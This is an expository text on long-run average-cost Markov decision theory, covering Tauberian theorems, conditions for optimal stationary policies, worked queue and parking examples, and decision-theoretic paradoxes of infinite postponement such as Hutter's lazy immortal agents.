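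Uniform convergence means that for every ε > 0, there is a single horizon length beyond which the optimal average is within ε of its limit for all starting states. For discounting, a single threshold for β must likewise work for every starting state. If there are finitely many states, convergence from each state implies uniform convergence, since we can take the longest of the required horizons.

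Ross's problem fails this condition. If the agent starts with a million free steps, its average cost is 0 over any horizon up to a million steps, but approaches 2 as the horizon grows. Other starting states have arbitrarily long free periods, so no single horizon is long enough for all of them.

Part of the proof shows how uniformity helps. Suppose the optimal discounted costs converge uniformly. We want to prove that the optimal average cost over a long horizon then can't be much lower than their limit, whereas in Ross's problem it is.

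1. Take a run whose average cost over n steps is close to the optimal average, c. It must contain a step from which the running average, counted afresh, stays below about c + ε for at least a small fixed fraction of n steps.
2. Fix a β close to 1. If n is large enough, this low-cost period carries almost all of the discount weight from that step on. The optimal discounted cost from the state at that step is therefore at most slightly above c.
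3. By uniform convergence, the limit of the discounted costs from that state is also at most slightly above c.
4. From the original starting state, the agent can reach that state in a finite number of steps, whose cost becomes negligible as β tends to 1. The limit from the starting state is therefore no higher.

In Ross's problem, the low-cost period in step 1 is the free period, and the argument fails at step 3. The discounted cost is close to 0 at the start of a long free period, but it tends to 2 as β tends to 1.

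For the other direction, suppose the optimal average cost over some long horizon were well above the limit. Every run would then have high running averages near the end of that horizon. A suitable discount factor gives these averages a fixed share of the weight, and by the first part of the proof, the other long-run averages can't be low enough to compensate, so the optimal discounted cost would be too high.

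In *Tauberian theorem for value functions*, Khlopin (2016) extends the result to two-player zero-sum games. *A Tauberian theorem for nonexpansive operators and applications to zero-sum stochastic games* (2015) derives Lehrer and Sorin's theorem from a more general one.

### What uniform convergence leaves open

The theorem compares discounted values with finite-horizon values, and the agent may use a different policy for each β or n. Renault distinguishes the limit value, which an agent can approach when the horizon is long and the agent knows its length, from the uniform value. A uniform value exists if, for every ε > 0, a single policy comes within ε of the limit value over all sufficiently long horizons.

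If there is a uniform value, the discounted values converge to it, and for every ε > 0 a single policy is within ε of the discounted optimum for all β near 1. Renault shows that the converse is false.

Mertens asked in 1987 whether uniform convergence of the values guarantees a uniform value. Monderer and Sorin showed in *Asymptotic Properties in Dynamic Programming* that it does not, using an example in which the values converge uniformly but no policy guarantees a positive long-run average.

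The agent in this example receives rewards in blocks, and its reward rate starts at 1 per step. To begin a block, it picks a length n, and its reward rate falls permanently by δₙ. It then receives nothing for about √n steps and the new rate at each step for the rest of the block. If it hasn't begun another block by the end of the current one, it receives 0 forever.

The charge tends to 0 as n grows, but extremely slowly. It is 1/2 for n = 18, 1/3 for n = 104,994 and 1/4 only when n is about 10²⁰.

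An agent that knows the horizon can use a single block of that length. As the horizon grows, the unrewarded steps and the penalty become negligible, so its average reward tends to 1. Later in the run, the optimal average over a long horizon tends to the current reward rate in the same way. The agent can never exceed that rate, so convergence is uniform.

Over an infinite run, the agent begins infinitely many blocks, but the charges can't add up to more than 1. It must therefore choose block lengths that grow so fast that the unrewarded steps at the start of a block repeatedly far outnumber all the steps before it. Each time, the running average falls almost to 0.

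Randomising over the block lengths doesn't help. Let nᵢ be the length at which the charge is 1/i. To keep its expected average above some positive level, the agent must start a paid period between nᵢ₋₁ and nᵢ with a probability that stays above some fixed positive number. Each such period carries a charge of about 1/i or more, and the sum of 1/i is infinite, so the total expected charge would exceed 1. The liminf of the agent's expected average is therefore 0, although it could average nearly 1 over any sufficiently long horizon known in advance.

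By contrast, if the discounted values converge uniformly, their limit is the highest limsup average that the agent can attain or approach, according to a proof by Lehrer and Monderer that Monderer and Sorin cite. In this example, the agent could use blocks of length n₁₀₀, n₂₀₀, n₄₀₀, and so on. The charges add up to 0.02, so the agent's average is about 0.98 or higher at the end of each block, but it falls almost to 0 before the next paid period.

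Even if a uniform value exists, there may be no optimal policy, as in the p-against-p² problem.

### When discount-optimal policies have good averages

Discount-optimal policies can have poor long-run averages even when the optimal discounted and finite-horizon values per step, from a given starting state, tend to the same limit. Suppose an agent receives 1 per step and can take a bonus once, at any step n, which raises that step's reward to 2. After taking the bonus, it receives 1 for another 2ⁿ steps and then 0 forever. From the start, the optimal value per step tends to 1 under both discounting and finite horizons, and an agent that never takes the bonus averages 1.

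But for every β, taking the bonus increases the discounted return once the penalty is far enough away. With β = 0.99, the agent takes the bonus at step 10 and receives a reward of 0 at every step from 1,035 on. The bonus adds one unit of reward, but taking it lowers the agent's long-run average from 1 to 0.

Ross gives a condition that rules this out. Let V(s) be the lowest total discounted cost from state s. Suppose that, for a sequence of discount factors tending to 1, V(s) exceeds the starting state's V by at most a fixed number N for every state s. Then the average costs of the discount-optimal policies converge to the lowest possible average cost from that starting state.

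Under a discount-optimal policy, the expected cost at each step is V for the current state minus β times the expected V for the next state. When we average over a long run, almost everything cancels except (1−β) times the average of V over the states visited. The average cost is therefore at most

(1−β)(V(start) + N).

As β tends to 1, the term (1−β)N vanishes. By the Tauberian inequality, the limit of (1−β)V(start) can't exceed the average cost of any policy.

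In Ross's counterexample, V is 2/(1−β) once the free steps are over, but only about 0.875/(1−β) at the start. The difference is 112.5 for β = 0.99 and grows without bound as β tends to 1, so the condition fails.

The condition holds in replacement problems when the agent starts in state 0, because V can exceed V(0) by at most the highest possible cost of the single step back to state 0. For example, in the climbing problem, where staying in state i costs 1/(i+1), an agent with β = 0.99 settles around state 10, with an average cost of about 0.1. With β = 0.9999, it settles around state 100, with an average cost of about 0.01.

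## Conditions that guarantee an optimal stationary policy

The climbing problem meets Ross's condition, which limits how far V(s) can exceed V(0), yet no deterministic stationary policy is optimal for it. V(0) can still exceed V(s) by any amount, because an agent that starts in a high state has avoided the cost of getting there. If the difference is bounded in both directions, an optimal deterministic stationary policy exists. The proof uses an equation that separates the long-run average cost from the advantage of starting in one state rather than another.

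### The optimality equation

The average-cost optimality equation is

g + h(s) = minimum over actions a of [C(s, a) + E h(next state)],

for every state s. Here C(s, a) is the cost of action a in state s, g is a single number, and h(s) is the relative cost of state s, which measures how much more the agent pays in total if it starts there. In words, the average cost per step plus the relative cost of the current state equals the immediate cost plus the expected relative cost of the next state, if the agent chooses the best action.

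Suppose a machine costs 1 per step to run and breaks down with probability 0.1 at each step. When it is broken, the agent can repair it in one step at a cost of 12, or leave it broken at a cost of 4 per step. If we set h(working) = 0, the equation has the solution g = 2 and h(broken) = 10:

- working: 2 + 0 = 1 + 0.1 × 10
- broken: 2 + 10 = 12 + 0, which is less than the 4 + 10 for leaving it broken.

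Repairing is therefore the best action. An average cycle has ten working steps and one repair, and costs 22 over 11 steps, or 2 per step.

Ross gives a short proof that a bounded solution yields an optimal policy. By the equation, whatever action the agent takes at a step,

expected cost of the step ≥ g + E h(current state) − E h(next state).

When we add this up over n steps, each relative cost appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except the first and the last. So

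expected total cost ≥ ng + h(first state) − E h(state after n steps).

If h is bounded, the last two terms divided by n go to zero as n grows, so no policy has an average cost below g. A deterministic stationary policy that always takes an action attaining the minimum turns every inequality into an equality, so its average cost is exactly g. The proof holds whether the average cost is defined with the liminf or the limsup.

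### Why boundedness matters

In the climbing problem, g = 0 and h(i) = −i solve the optimality equation, and this g is the correct optimal average cost. Climbing attains the minimum in every state i, because it costs 1 and gives 1 − (i+1) = −i, while staying costs 1/(i+1) and gives the larger value 1/(i+1) − i. But an agent that always climbs has an average cost of 1, the highest possible.

After n climbs from state 0, the telescoping sum gives a total cost of n × 0 + h(0) − h(n) = n. The problem is that the last relative cost, h(n), is as large in magnitude as the total cost, so it doesn't vanish when divided by n.

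### Letting the discount factor tend to 1

Derman had already shown that a bounded solution is sufficient, but as Ross points out, this condition can't be checked directly. The vanishing-discount method, which Ross took from Taylor's work on replacement problems, constructs a solution from discounted problems.

1. For each β, the lowest discounted cost satisfies V(s) = min [C(s, a) + β E V(next state)]. As β tends to 1, V usually grows without bound.

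2. Subtract V(0) from both sides and write h_β(s) for V(s) − V(0). This gives

   (1−β)V(0) + h_β(s) = min [C(s, a) + β E h_β(next state)].

3. Suppose that for some sequence of discount factors tending to 1, every h_β(s) lies between −N and N. With countably many states, we can then pick a subsequence along which h_β(s) converges to some h(s) in every state, and (1−β)V(0) converges to some g.

4. Take the limit on both sides. Because the h_β are bounded, the expectation of h_β converges to the expectation of h, and the result is the optimality equation.

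For the machine, V is about 199 in the working state and 209 in the broken state when β = 0.99. When β = 0.9999, the values are about 19,999 and 20,009. Both values grow about a hundredfold, but their difference stays close to 10.

Ross also shows that if each state has finitely many actions, any limit of the discount-optimal policies along such a sequence is average-optimal. In the climbing problem, where the lower bound fails, the limit is "always climb".

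### A bounded time to reach one state

Derman and Veinott found a condition on the transitions that guarantees a bounded solution. Under every deterministic stationary policy, the agent must return to each state in finite expected time, and its expected time to reach state 0 must be at most some number T, whatever state it starts in. Ross drops the first requirement and needs the second only for the discount-optimal policies along one sequence of discount factors β tending to 1.

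Suppose costs lie between 0 and M and the expected time to reach state 0 is at most N. An agent that starts in state s incurs an expected cost of at most MN before it reaches state 0, so V(s) is at most V(0) + MN. The delay before reaching state 0 lowers the discounted cost from then on by at most a fraction 1 − βᴺ, which is no more than N(1−β). Since V(0) is at most M/(1−β), this reduction is at most MN, so V(s) is at least V(0) − MN. Therefore V(s) and V(0) differ by at most MN for every β in the sequence.

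The condition holds, for example, if every action in every state leads to state 0 with probability at least α. The expected time to get there is then at most 1/α. Ross shows that such a problem is equivalent to a discounted one. At each step, the agent can be thought of as tossing a coin that lands heads with probability α and going to state 0 if it does. A cycle between two heads lasts more than t steps with probability (1−α)ᵗ, so costs later in the cycle count for less, as they do under discounting. The average cost of a stationary policy is α times its discounted cost with β = 1 − α, in a problem where the coin's resets have been removed from the transitions. If the chance of a reset is 1% at each step, the agent can solve a discounted problem with β = 0.99 and doesn't need to take a limit as β approaches 1.

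Many practical problems have no such bound. If at most one customer can leave a queue per step, a queue of a million customers takes at least a million steps to empty. Cavazos-Cadena, in *Weak Conditions for the Existence of Optimal Stationary Policies*, notes that the strong recurrence conditions are also necessary for a bounded solution, so a theory that covers most queues has to allow unbounded relative costs.

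*Denumerable Undiscounted Semi-Markov Decision Processes with Unbounded Rewards* (Federgruen, Schweitzer and Tijms, 1983) gives conditions for an optimal stationary policy when rewards can be unbounded. From each state, the expected time and the expected total of absolute rewards before the agent reaches some finite set of states must be finite under every stationary policy, though these expectations may grow from state to state. The agent must also be able to get between any two states in the finite set to which it can keep returning. With an upper bound on rewards and some continuity, a fixed-point theorem yields a solution without discounting. If the solution is unbounded, a further regularity condition is needed to conclude that it yields an optimal policy. One application is a set of furnaces that need occasional overhauls, where a policy may settle into different patterns depending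 on how it starts.

### Sennott's bounds and the optimality inequality

If there are finitely many states, the relative discounted costs are bounded exactly when the best average is the same from every starting state, as Sennott notes in *Average Reward Optimization Theory for Denumerable State Spaces*. Her conditions for infinitely many states treat the two directions differently. Their core is a pair of bounds,

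−N ≤ V(s) − V(0) ≤ M(s),

for all β close to 1. The lower bound must be the same for all states, but the upper bound can grow with s. Remote states may therefore be arbitrarily expensive, but not arbitrarily cheap.

With these weaker bounds, step 4 of the vanishing-discount method can fail. A next state with probability 1/1,000 and relative cost 1,000 adds 1 to the expectation. If such contributions come from more and more remote states as β tends to 1, they are present for every β but missing from the limit. Since no relative cost is below −N, the limit can only lose positive amounts. The method then gives a policy f with

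g + h(s) ≥ C(s, f(s)) + E h(next state).

This is the average-cost optimality inequality, and it is enough to make f optimal. Telescoping it bounds the total expected cost of f over n steps by ng + h(first state) + N, so the average cost of f is at most g. Optimality also requires that no other policy has an average cost below g. This follows from the Tauberian inequality, because g is the limit of the optimal discounted costs per step.

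The optimality inequality can hold even when the optimality equation does not. Feinberg and colleagues cite an example with countably many states and finite action sets from Cavazos-Cadena's *A counterexample on the optimality equation in Markov decision chains* (1991).

A simpler problem with no choices shows how a solution can fail to exist. The agent incurs a cost of 1, then enters a zero-cost period that lasts L steps with probability 1/(L(L+1)). After that, it incurs a cost of 1 at every step. The zero-cost period lasts at least k steps with probability 1/k, so the expected number of zero-cost steps among the next million is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, or about 14.4, and the average cost tends to 1.

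With L free steps left, the equation requires 1 + h(L) = 0 + h(L−1), so each further free step lowers the relative cost by 1. The expected length of the free period is infinite, so the expected relative cost of the next state at the draw would be minus infinity, and the equation has no solution. The inequality holds with g = 1 and h = 0 everywhere, since no cost is above 1.

### Schäl's condition and its relaxations

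Schäl extended the method to general state spaces in 1993. His Assumption B measures relative costs from the cheapest starting point. Let m be the infimum of V(s) over all states, for a given β. The assumption is that

- the lowest average cost is finite from at least one state, and
- for each state s, V(s) − m is bounded as β tends to 1.

This, together with suitable continuity and compactness conditions, gives the inequality and an optimal deterministic stationary policy. Feinberg and colleagues explain that Assumption B is equivalent to Sennott's assumptions for the inequality.

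The climbing problem violates this condition. An agent that starts high enough can stay there at almost no cost, so m is 0 for every β. But V(0) is about 18 for β = 0.99 and 198 for β = 0.9999, and it grows without bound as β approaches 1.

Feinberg, Kasyanov and Zadoianchuk relaxed the second part in *Average-Cost Markov Decision Processes with Weakly Continuous Transition Probabilities* (2012). For each state s, V(s) − m can be unbounded as β tends to 1, as long as it keeps returning below some fixed level. An optimal deterministic stationary policy still exists.

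Feinberg and colleagues later formulated the condition for a single sequence of discount factors, such as 0.9, 0.99, 0.999. For each state, V(s) − m must not tend to infinity along that sequence. This implies the 2012 condition, which already guaranteed an optimal policy, but they can also recover stronger conclusions, previously established under Assumption B, by checking only that sequence. With finitely many actions, for example, the full optimality equation holds if V(s) − m also converges in every state along the sequence and very large values at the next state contribute a negligible part of the expectation.

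### Costs that rise in remote states

The bounds on V can be hard to verify, because V is the solution of an optimisation problem. Cavazos-Cadena replaces them with two conditions that we can often check from the description of a queue. First, for any number r, the cost is at least r in all but finitely many states. Second, some stationary policy, not necessarily a good one, has a finite average cost and takes the agent from any state to any other in finite expected time. Under these two conditions, an optimal deterministic stationary policy exists if the action sets are compact and costs and transitions are continuous in the action.

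The upper bound comes from the known policy: an agent in state s can follow it until it reaches state 0 and then act optimally, so V(s) − V(0) is at most the expected cost of reaching state 0. For the lower bound, the rising costs ensure that, when β is close to 1, V is smallest at a state in a fixed finite set. The agent can reach any state in that set from state 0 at a finite expected cost.

This argument left open whether the full equation holds. Cavazos-Cadena proved in *Solution to the Optimality Equation in a Class of Markov Decision Chains* that it does, and that the lowest average cost is the same whether the average is defined by the liminf or the limsup.

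Being certain to reach a good state is not enough if the costs along the way can be too high. *On the Minimum Pair Approach for Average-Cost Markov Decision Processes* (2019) discusses an example in which the agent has no choices. From state i, the agent moves to state 0 with probability 1/(i+1) and otherwise to state i+1, at a cost of i+1. State 0 has no cost, and the agent never leaves it. If the agent starts in state 1, the probability that it has not reached state 0 after n steps is 1/(n+1), but in that case its next step has a cost of n+2. Its expected cost per step therefore tends to 1, although the average cost tends to 0 in almost every run. The example satisfies neither Assumption B nor its 2012 relaxation.

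Rising costs also help in the convex-analytic method, which doesn't use the optimality equation. *Optimality of Stationary and Deterministic Policies and Relaxed Existence Conditions* (Arapostathis and Yüksel, 2021) describes this method, which minimises the average cost directly over the long-run shares of time that the agent can spend in each state and action. The average cost is linear in these shares, so the problem is a linear programme. If the average cost is at most 10, the agent spends at most 1% of its time in states that cost 1,000 or more, which prevents the shares from shifting to ever more remote states, as they do in the stopping problem.

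Arapostathis and Yüksel argue that this method needs weaker conditions than the optimality equation, which usually requires strong recurrence. That requirement is often too strong for hidden-state problems in which beliefs serve as states. The optimal policy may have to randomise, but Arapostathis and Yüksel give mild conditions under which a deterministic one exists. Without recurrence, the policy may be optimal only from some starting states.

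### Continuity and Lyapunov functions

*On the existence of optimal stationary policies for average Markov decision processes* defines the distance between two deterministic stationary policies as the sum of rⁱ over all states i in which they differ, where r is below 1/2. With r = 0.1, two policies less than 0.001 apart take the same actions in states 0 to 3. If each state has finitely many actions, the set of policies is compact, so an optimal one exists whenever the average cost is continuous under this distance. Costs may be unbounded both above and below.

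The paper illustrates this with a version of Puterman's problem in which staying in state i costs 1/i and moving up is free. If two policies agree in the first k states, their average costs from state 1 differ by less than 1/k. The average cost is therefore continuous in the policy, and the policy of always moving up is optimal, with an average cost of 0. In the climbing problem, the average isn't continuous at "always climb".

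A Lyapunov function is a way of proving that the agent comes back to state 0 soon enough under every policy. Hordijk's version is a function ℓ such that, for every state and action,

ℓ(s) ≥ 1 + |C(s, a)| + the expected value of ℓ at the next state, counting 0 if that is state 0.

Telescoping this inequality shows that ℓ(s) is at least the expected number of steps before the agent reaches state 0, plus the expected total of absolute costs on the way. The condition also requires some continuity in the action. In addition, under every stationary policy, the expected value of ℓ after n steps, counting only runs that haven't yet reached state 0, must tend to 0 as n grows. Cavazos-Cadena (1996), in *Undiscounted Value Iteration in Stable Markov Decision Chains with Bounded Rewards*, notes that for bounded rewards this kind of condition guarantees a possibly unbounded solution that yields optimal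 stationary policies. The disadvantage of the condition is that it restricts every stationary policy, including ones that no sensible agent would follow.

The Lyapunov condition guarantees an optimal stationary policy for expected averages, but *A Counterexample on Sample-Path Optimality in Stable Markov Decision Chains* (Cavazos-Cadena, Montes-de-Oca and Sladký, 2014) shows that this guarantee fails under a strong sample-path criterion. Under this kind of criterion, an optimal policy's running average must, with probability one, eventually stay above any level below g, and no other policy's running average may exceed a level higher than g infinitely often.

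Rare, large rewards can make this impossible, as a small betting problem shows. In state 0, the agent either makes no bet or picks a whole number k ≥ 2. It wins a bet with probability 1/(k log k) and moves to a state that gives reward k and returns it to state 0. Otherwise it stays in state 0 and gets no reward. The agent always returns to state 0 within two steps, and the expected reward from a bet is at most 1.45, so the Lyapunov condition holds. Always picking 2 gives the best expected average, about 0.84.

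Suppose the agent picks 10n on its n-th bet. Its expected prize is 1/log(10n), which tends to 0, and so does its expected average. But the probabilities of winning sum to infinity, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma the agent wins infinitely often. Each win gives a reward of 10n within the first 2n steps, which raises the running average to at least 5. No policy is optimal under the strong criterion, because this policy's running average exceeds 0.84 infinitely often in almost every run.

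### The parking example and a queue

We can test these conditions on Ross's parking example, which has the same form as the Fisher–Ross problem, and on a queue with controlled service. In the parking example, every stationary policy has an average cost above 1/3.

The queue's state is the number of customers, i, and each customer costs 1 per step. At each step, the number rises by one with probability 0.2. If there are customers, it falls by one with probability 0.3 under slow service, which is free, or 0.4 under fast service, which costs 2 per step.

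| | Parking example | Queue |
|---|---|---|
| Longest expected time to reach state 0 | 2ⁱ steps from i′ | 10i steps from i |
| Upper bound on V(s) − V(0) | 0 | 5i² + 25i |
| Lower bound on V(s) − V(0) | none (tends to −2ⁱ/3 in i′) | 0 |
| Optimal stationary policy | none | exists |

Both problems violate the Derman–Veinott condition because the expected time to reach state 0 isn't bounded over all states. The parking example also violates Sennott's lower bound and Assumption B. For any fixed β, an agent that starts parked in a high enough state has a discounted cost close to 0, while V(0) is more than 1/(3(1−β)). That bound is over 33 for β = 0.99 and over 3,333 for β = 0.9999. The difference between the two costs tends to infinity along every sequence of discount factors approaching 1, so the relaxed conditions fail too.

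The optimality equation still has a solution in the parking example, with g = 1/3, h(0) = 0, h(i) = −(2ⁱ + 2)/3 and h(i′) = −2ⁱ/3. Climbing attains the minimum in every numbered state, but an agent that never parks has an average cost of 1/2. A function ℓ of the required size also exists, since the longest expected time to reach state 0 from state i is 2ⁱ + 2. Only the last part of the Lyapunov condition fails. Under "always climb", the agent avoids state 0 for n steps with probability about 1/2ⁿ, but ℓ has then grown by a factor of about 2ⁿ, so the expected value doesn't tend to 0.

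In the queue, costs are high in remote states. Starting with customers waiting can't have a lower expected cost than starting with an empty queue, so V(i) − V(0) is never negative. It is also at most the expected cost of emptying the queue with slow service, which is 5i² + 25i. These bounds hold for every β, so the queue meets Sennott's bounds and Assumption B. It also meets Cavazos-Cadena's conditions, because the cost rises with i and always using slow service gives a finite average cost of 2.

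We can solve the optimality equation explicitly. The first customer adds about 8.3 to the relative cost, the second 15.7, the third 21.7, the fourth 26.7, and each later one 5 more than the one before. Fast service costs 2 and raises the chance of a departure by 0.1, so it is worthwhile when having one fewer customer lowers the relative cost by more than 20. The optimal policy therefore uses slow service for one or two customers and fast service for three or more. Its average cost is 38/23, or about 1.65, compared with 2 for always using either speed.

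The telescoping proof still works even though the relative costs are unbounded. Whatever the agent does, a busy queue is more likely to shrink than to grow, so the expected relative cost after n steps stays bounded, and its ratio to n goes to zero as n grows.

For more complicated queues, an existence proof can complete a result about the form of the best policy. *On the existence of optimal stationary policies for average Markov decision processes* considers a queue served by several groups of servers that the agent can switch on and off. Earlier work had shown that an optimal policy, if one exists, first switches on the groups with the lowest ratio of running cost to speed. The paper proves that one exists when the averages converge uniformly over all policies. Cao and Xie (2015), in *A New Condition for the Existence of Optimal Stationary Policies*, give a condition for continuous-time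 queues that is closely related to the queue's stability, so proving that the queue doesn't grow without limit can also help to show that an optimal stationary policy exists.

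## How an agent can postpone at no cost to its average

The queue's operator could leave fast service on for the first million steps, then switch to the optimal policy, and still have the lowest possible average cost. A finite delay like this doesn't change the average, however long it is, and neither do some kinds of neglect that go on forever.

Suppose two streams of rewards lie between 0 and M, and differ at d(n) of the first n steps. Their totals after n steps differ by at most M × d(n), so their running averages differ by at most

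M × d(n)/n.

This tends to 0 if the streams differ at only finitely many steps, or at a set of steps with density zero. The running averages then have the same liminf and limsup, and the same limit if there is one.

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for each step it works and 0 for every other step. The table compares an agent that idles for the first million steps with one that works except at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, when it performs an unrewarded duty.

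| Steps so far | Average if it idles for the first million steps | Average if it does the duty at square-numbered steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0 | 0.999 |
| 2 million | 0.5 | 0.9993 |
| 100 million | 0.99 | 0.9999 |
| 1 trillion | 0.999999 | 0.999999 |

After a trillion steps, each agent has given up exactly a million rewards. The second agent will give up infinitely many more, but both averages tend to 1.

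By the same arithmetic, rewards earned too rarely do not raise the average. If only the duty earns a reward, an agent that performs it only at the square-numbered steps performs it infinitely often but averages 0, the same as an agent that never performs it.

The rewards must be bounded. If the duty at step k² lowers the reward by 2k − 1 for every k ≥ 1, the total loss after k² steps is k², so the average falls by 1 even though the duties have density zero.

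### What a finite record can show

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) points out that an agent can follow any policy for the first k steps and an optimal one afterwards. If its early actions have no lasting effects, its average reward is the same for every k.

An observer therefore can't tell from a finite record whether an agent will do well or badly on average. An agent that has stayed in state 1 of the original two-state problem for a million steps may leave at the next step and still attain the best possible average. Likewise, an agent that has worked for a million steps may idle from then on.

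The exception is an irreversible move that lowers the best average the agent can still reach. An agent that stops in state 10 of the stopping problem can never average more than 0.9, and this is immediately visible in the record. Such moves are common outside simple models. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) gives the example of losing an arm.

When outcomes depend partly on chance, even an irreversible loss may be weak evidence of how good the policy is. In Ross's gambling problem, even a nearly optimal policy sometimes ends in ruin.

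### Now or one step later

In *Noûs* in 1983, John Pollock asked when one should drink a bottle of EverBetter Wine, which improves forever. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reproduces the passage. Let the wine's quality on day n be 1 − 1/n, and suppose the drinker cares only about the quality on the day she drinks it, so waiting carries no penalty.

If she compares drinking today with drinking tomorrow, drinking tomorrow is always better. She makes the same comparison every day, so she never drinks. Each comparison is correct, but leaving the bottle closed today doesn't guarantee that she will open it tomorrow. The value of waiting depends on what she does later, and if she keeps using this rule she gets nothing.

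Hutter's 2006 paper describes an agent with the same numbers, which receives a single reward of (k−1)/k if it first acts at step k. If it plans two steps ahead, it always finds that waiting one step and then acting is better than acting now. At the next step it makes the same kind of plan again, so it never acts and never receives a reward.

In the stopping problem, looking further ahead doesn't fix this. The value of every state is 1, because the agent can always stop later. Continuing preserves this value, while stopping in state n reduces it to 1 − 1/n. An agent that refuses to lower this value will therefore never stop, and no single step causes the loss.

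Predicting her own later choices correctly doesn't help the drinker either, even if she always chooses what is best given those predictions. If she waits on day n, her best choice on day n+1 is worth at least 1 − 1/(n+1), which is more than she gets by drinking on day n. So she should wait every day, but then she never drinks, which is worse than drinking on any day after the first. No rule that covers every day, even a randomised one, makes each day's choice the best response to the later choices.

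Delay can also require an agent to give up some utility at every step. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) gives an example in which an agent owns a reservoir of utility that doubles at every step but takes a fixed amount of utility to maintain. The agent can tap the whole reservoir once. If the reservoir starts at 10 units and maintenance takes 1 unit per step, then after ten steps the agent has given up 10 units and the reservoir holds 10,240. Waiting another step always looks worthwhile, so an agent with an endless future maintains the reservoir forever and never taps it.

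An average-reward agent would do slightly better in this case. It averages −1 if it never taps the reservoir and 0 if it ever does, so it has a reason to tap the reservoir eventually but no reason to do so on any particular day.

### Choosing one at a time or all at once

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, discuss puzzles in which many individually sensible choices add up to a disaster. In one of them, Satan's apple, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve. She can safely eat any finite number of pieces, but if she eats infinitely many, she must leave the Garden of Eden, and staying there matters more to her than any amount of apple.

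Whatever else Eve takes, she does better by taking one more piece. If she takes finitely many others, she stays in the Garden and has more to eat. If she takes infinitely many others, she has to leave anyway but still gets the extra piece. If she decides on each piece separately, this reasoning leads her to take them all.

Now suppose Eve can bind herself in advance by choosing once which set of pieces to take. If the first piece is half the apple, the second a quarter, and so on, she can bind herself to take the first ten and get 99.9% of the apple. Taking eleven would be slightly better, and no number is best, but binding lets her avoid expulsion.

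Even if Eve expects to take all the other pieces of the apple, she should still take this one, so her disastrous policy is consistent with her reasoning at every step. This is not true of postponing the wine forever, because a drinker who expects never to drink it should open the bottle today.

Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that when an agent faces infinitely many decisions, it matters whether it makes them separately or together. They apply this to Dutch books, which are collections of bets that an agent would accept one by one but that together guarantee a loss. Philosophers often treat vulnerability to a Dutch book as a sign of irrationality. Arntzenius and colleagues think this inference fails when the collection is infinite, and they take this as evidence that reasonable probabilities need not be countably additive.

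Long-run averages aren't countably additive either, since they give each step a weight of zero. Crooked Timber's *Paradoxes and infinity* criticizes drawing practical lessons from such cases. It contrasts this approach with Peter Wakker's, which avoids the paradoxes through a technical restriction on which events are considered.

The usual definition of an optimal policy compares complete policies, so it assumes that the agent commits to one. In the stopping problem, the danger arises when the agent reconsiders its choice at every step.

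### Three ways out

One reply is to settle for something good enough. The drinker might accept any wine within 0.01 of perfect and drink on day 100. This works if she measures the shortfall from the best possible quality, but it is less reliable if she looks only at the next day's improvement. If she drinks as soon as waiting another day would add less than 0.0001, she still drinks on day 100, but her shortfall is 0.01, a hundred times her tolerance.

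If the quality on day n is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, the same rule makes her drink on day 10,000, at a quality of about 9.8. The quality grows without limit, so whichever day she drinks, she could have improved it by any fixed amount by waiting long enough.

A tolerance also doesn't limit delays that leave the average unchanged. In the two-state problem, leaving at step one million is exactly optimal, so it falls within any tolerance of the best average.

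Another reply is to commit to a date. A drinker who commits to day 1,000 gets a quality of 0.999. On day 1,000, however, she would prefer day 1,001, and if she can revise the plan, she faces the same choice again. An agent that plans every day to drink in a hundred days' time never drinks. She has to make a commitment that she can't undo or has some independent reason to keep.

Arntzenius and colleagues hold that if a decision rule leads to disaster only for agents that can't bind themselves, that doesn't count against the rule. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argues that this principle has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and suggests rejecting it. His objection has some force here, because an agent that has to decide one step at a time still needs a way to decide, and telling it that the rule would have worked if it had been able to bind itself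 doesn't help.

One can also deny that such preferences are rational. The natural requirement is continuity: two plans that agree for long enough must be almost equally good. The drinker's preferences violate continuity in the same way as the average reward does in the stopping problem. If preferences are continuous and each step offers finitely many actions, a best plan exists.

If preferences must be continuous, everything after some date hardly matters, as under discounting. Someone who thinks that a good state lasting forever is much better than one that ends, however late, has discontinuous preferences and would have to give them up. That seems a lot to ask just to guarantee that a best plan exists.

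### Immortal agents are lazy

If the drinker's lifetime is finite, the best choice is to drink on the last day. Hutter's 2003 paper shows what happens when the lifetime grows without limit. The paper introduces AIXI, a theoretical model of an agent that maximises reward in an unknown environment. It also poses a problem about work and holidays for an agent that already knows its environment.

A day of work pays 0. After √l consecutive days of work, the agent can take l days of holiday, which pay 1 each. If it will live for m days, its best plan is to work for s days and then rest for the remaining s² days, where

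s + s² = m.

Its total reward is s² = m + 1/2 − √(m + 1/4). Splitting the work into shorter periods would be less efficient. For example, two days of work earn four days of holiday, so repeating that cycle gives an average of only 2/3.

| Lifetime in days | Days of work | Days of holiday | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 0.667 |
| 110 | 10 | 100 | 0.909 |
| 10,100 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.990 |
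| 1,001,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.999 |

As the lifetime grows, the average rises towards 1, but the first holiday comes later. In the limit the agent works forever and its reward is 0, the worst possible result. Hutter sums up this endless postponement by saying that immortal agents are lazy.

The average-reward objective doesn't require this behaviour. Suppose the agent works for 1 day and rests for 1, works for 2 and rests for 4, works for 3 and rests for 9, and so on. After k rounds its average reward is (2k+1)/(2k+4), which is about 0.985 for k = 100. The next period of work barely lowers it, so the average tends to 1 and this policy is optimal. The failure comes from using the limit of the best plans for finite lifetimes, because that limit can be a bad plan, as in the stopping problem.

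The 2006 example, by contrast, offers only a single reward of (k−1)/k. For a lifetime of m steps, the best time to act is the last step, so the limiting plan is again never to act. Hutter's agent therefore loses a total reward that could have been arbitrarily close to 1. An average-reward agent would be indifferent to this loss, because a single bounded reward doesn't affect an infinite average, which is 0 whatever the agent does.

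### Trusting a successor to act

In these examples the agent postpones because acting later is better, or because it plans for a horizon that keeps receding. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent that postpones because it trusts its future self. Its goal is for someone to press a button, and it doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, it faces the same situation at the next step with the same program.

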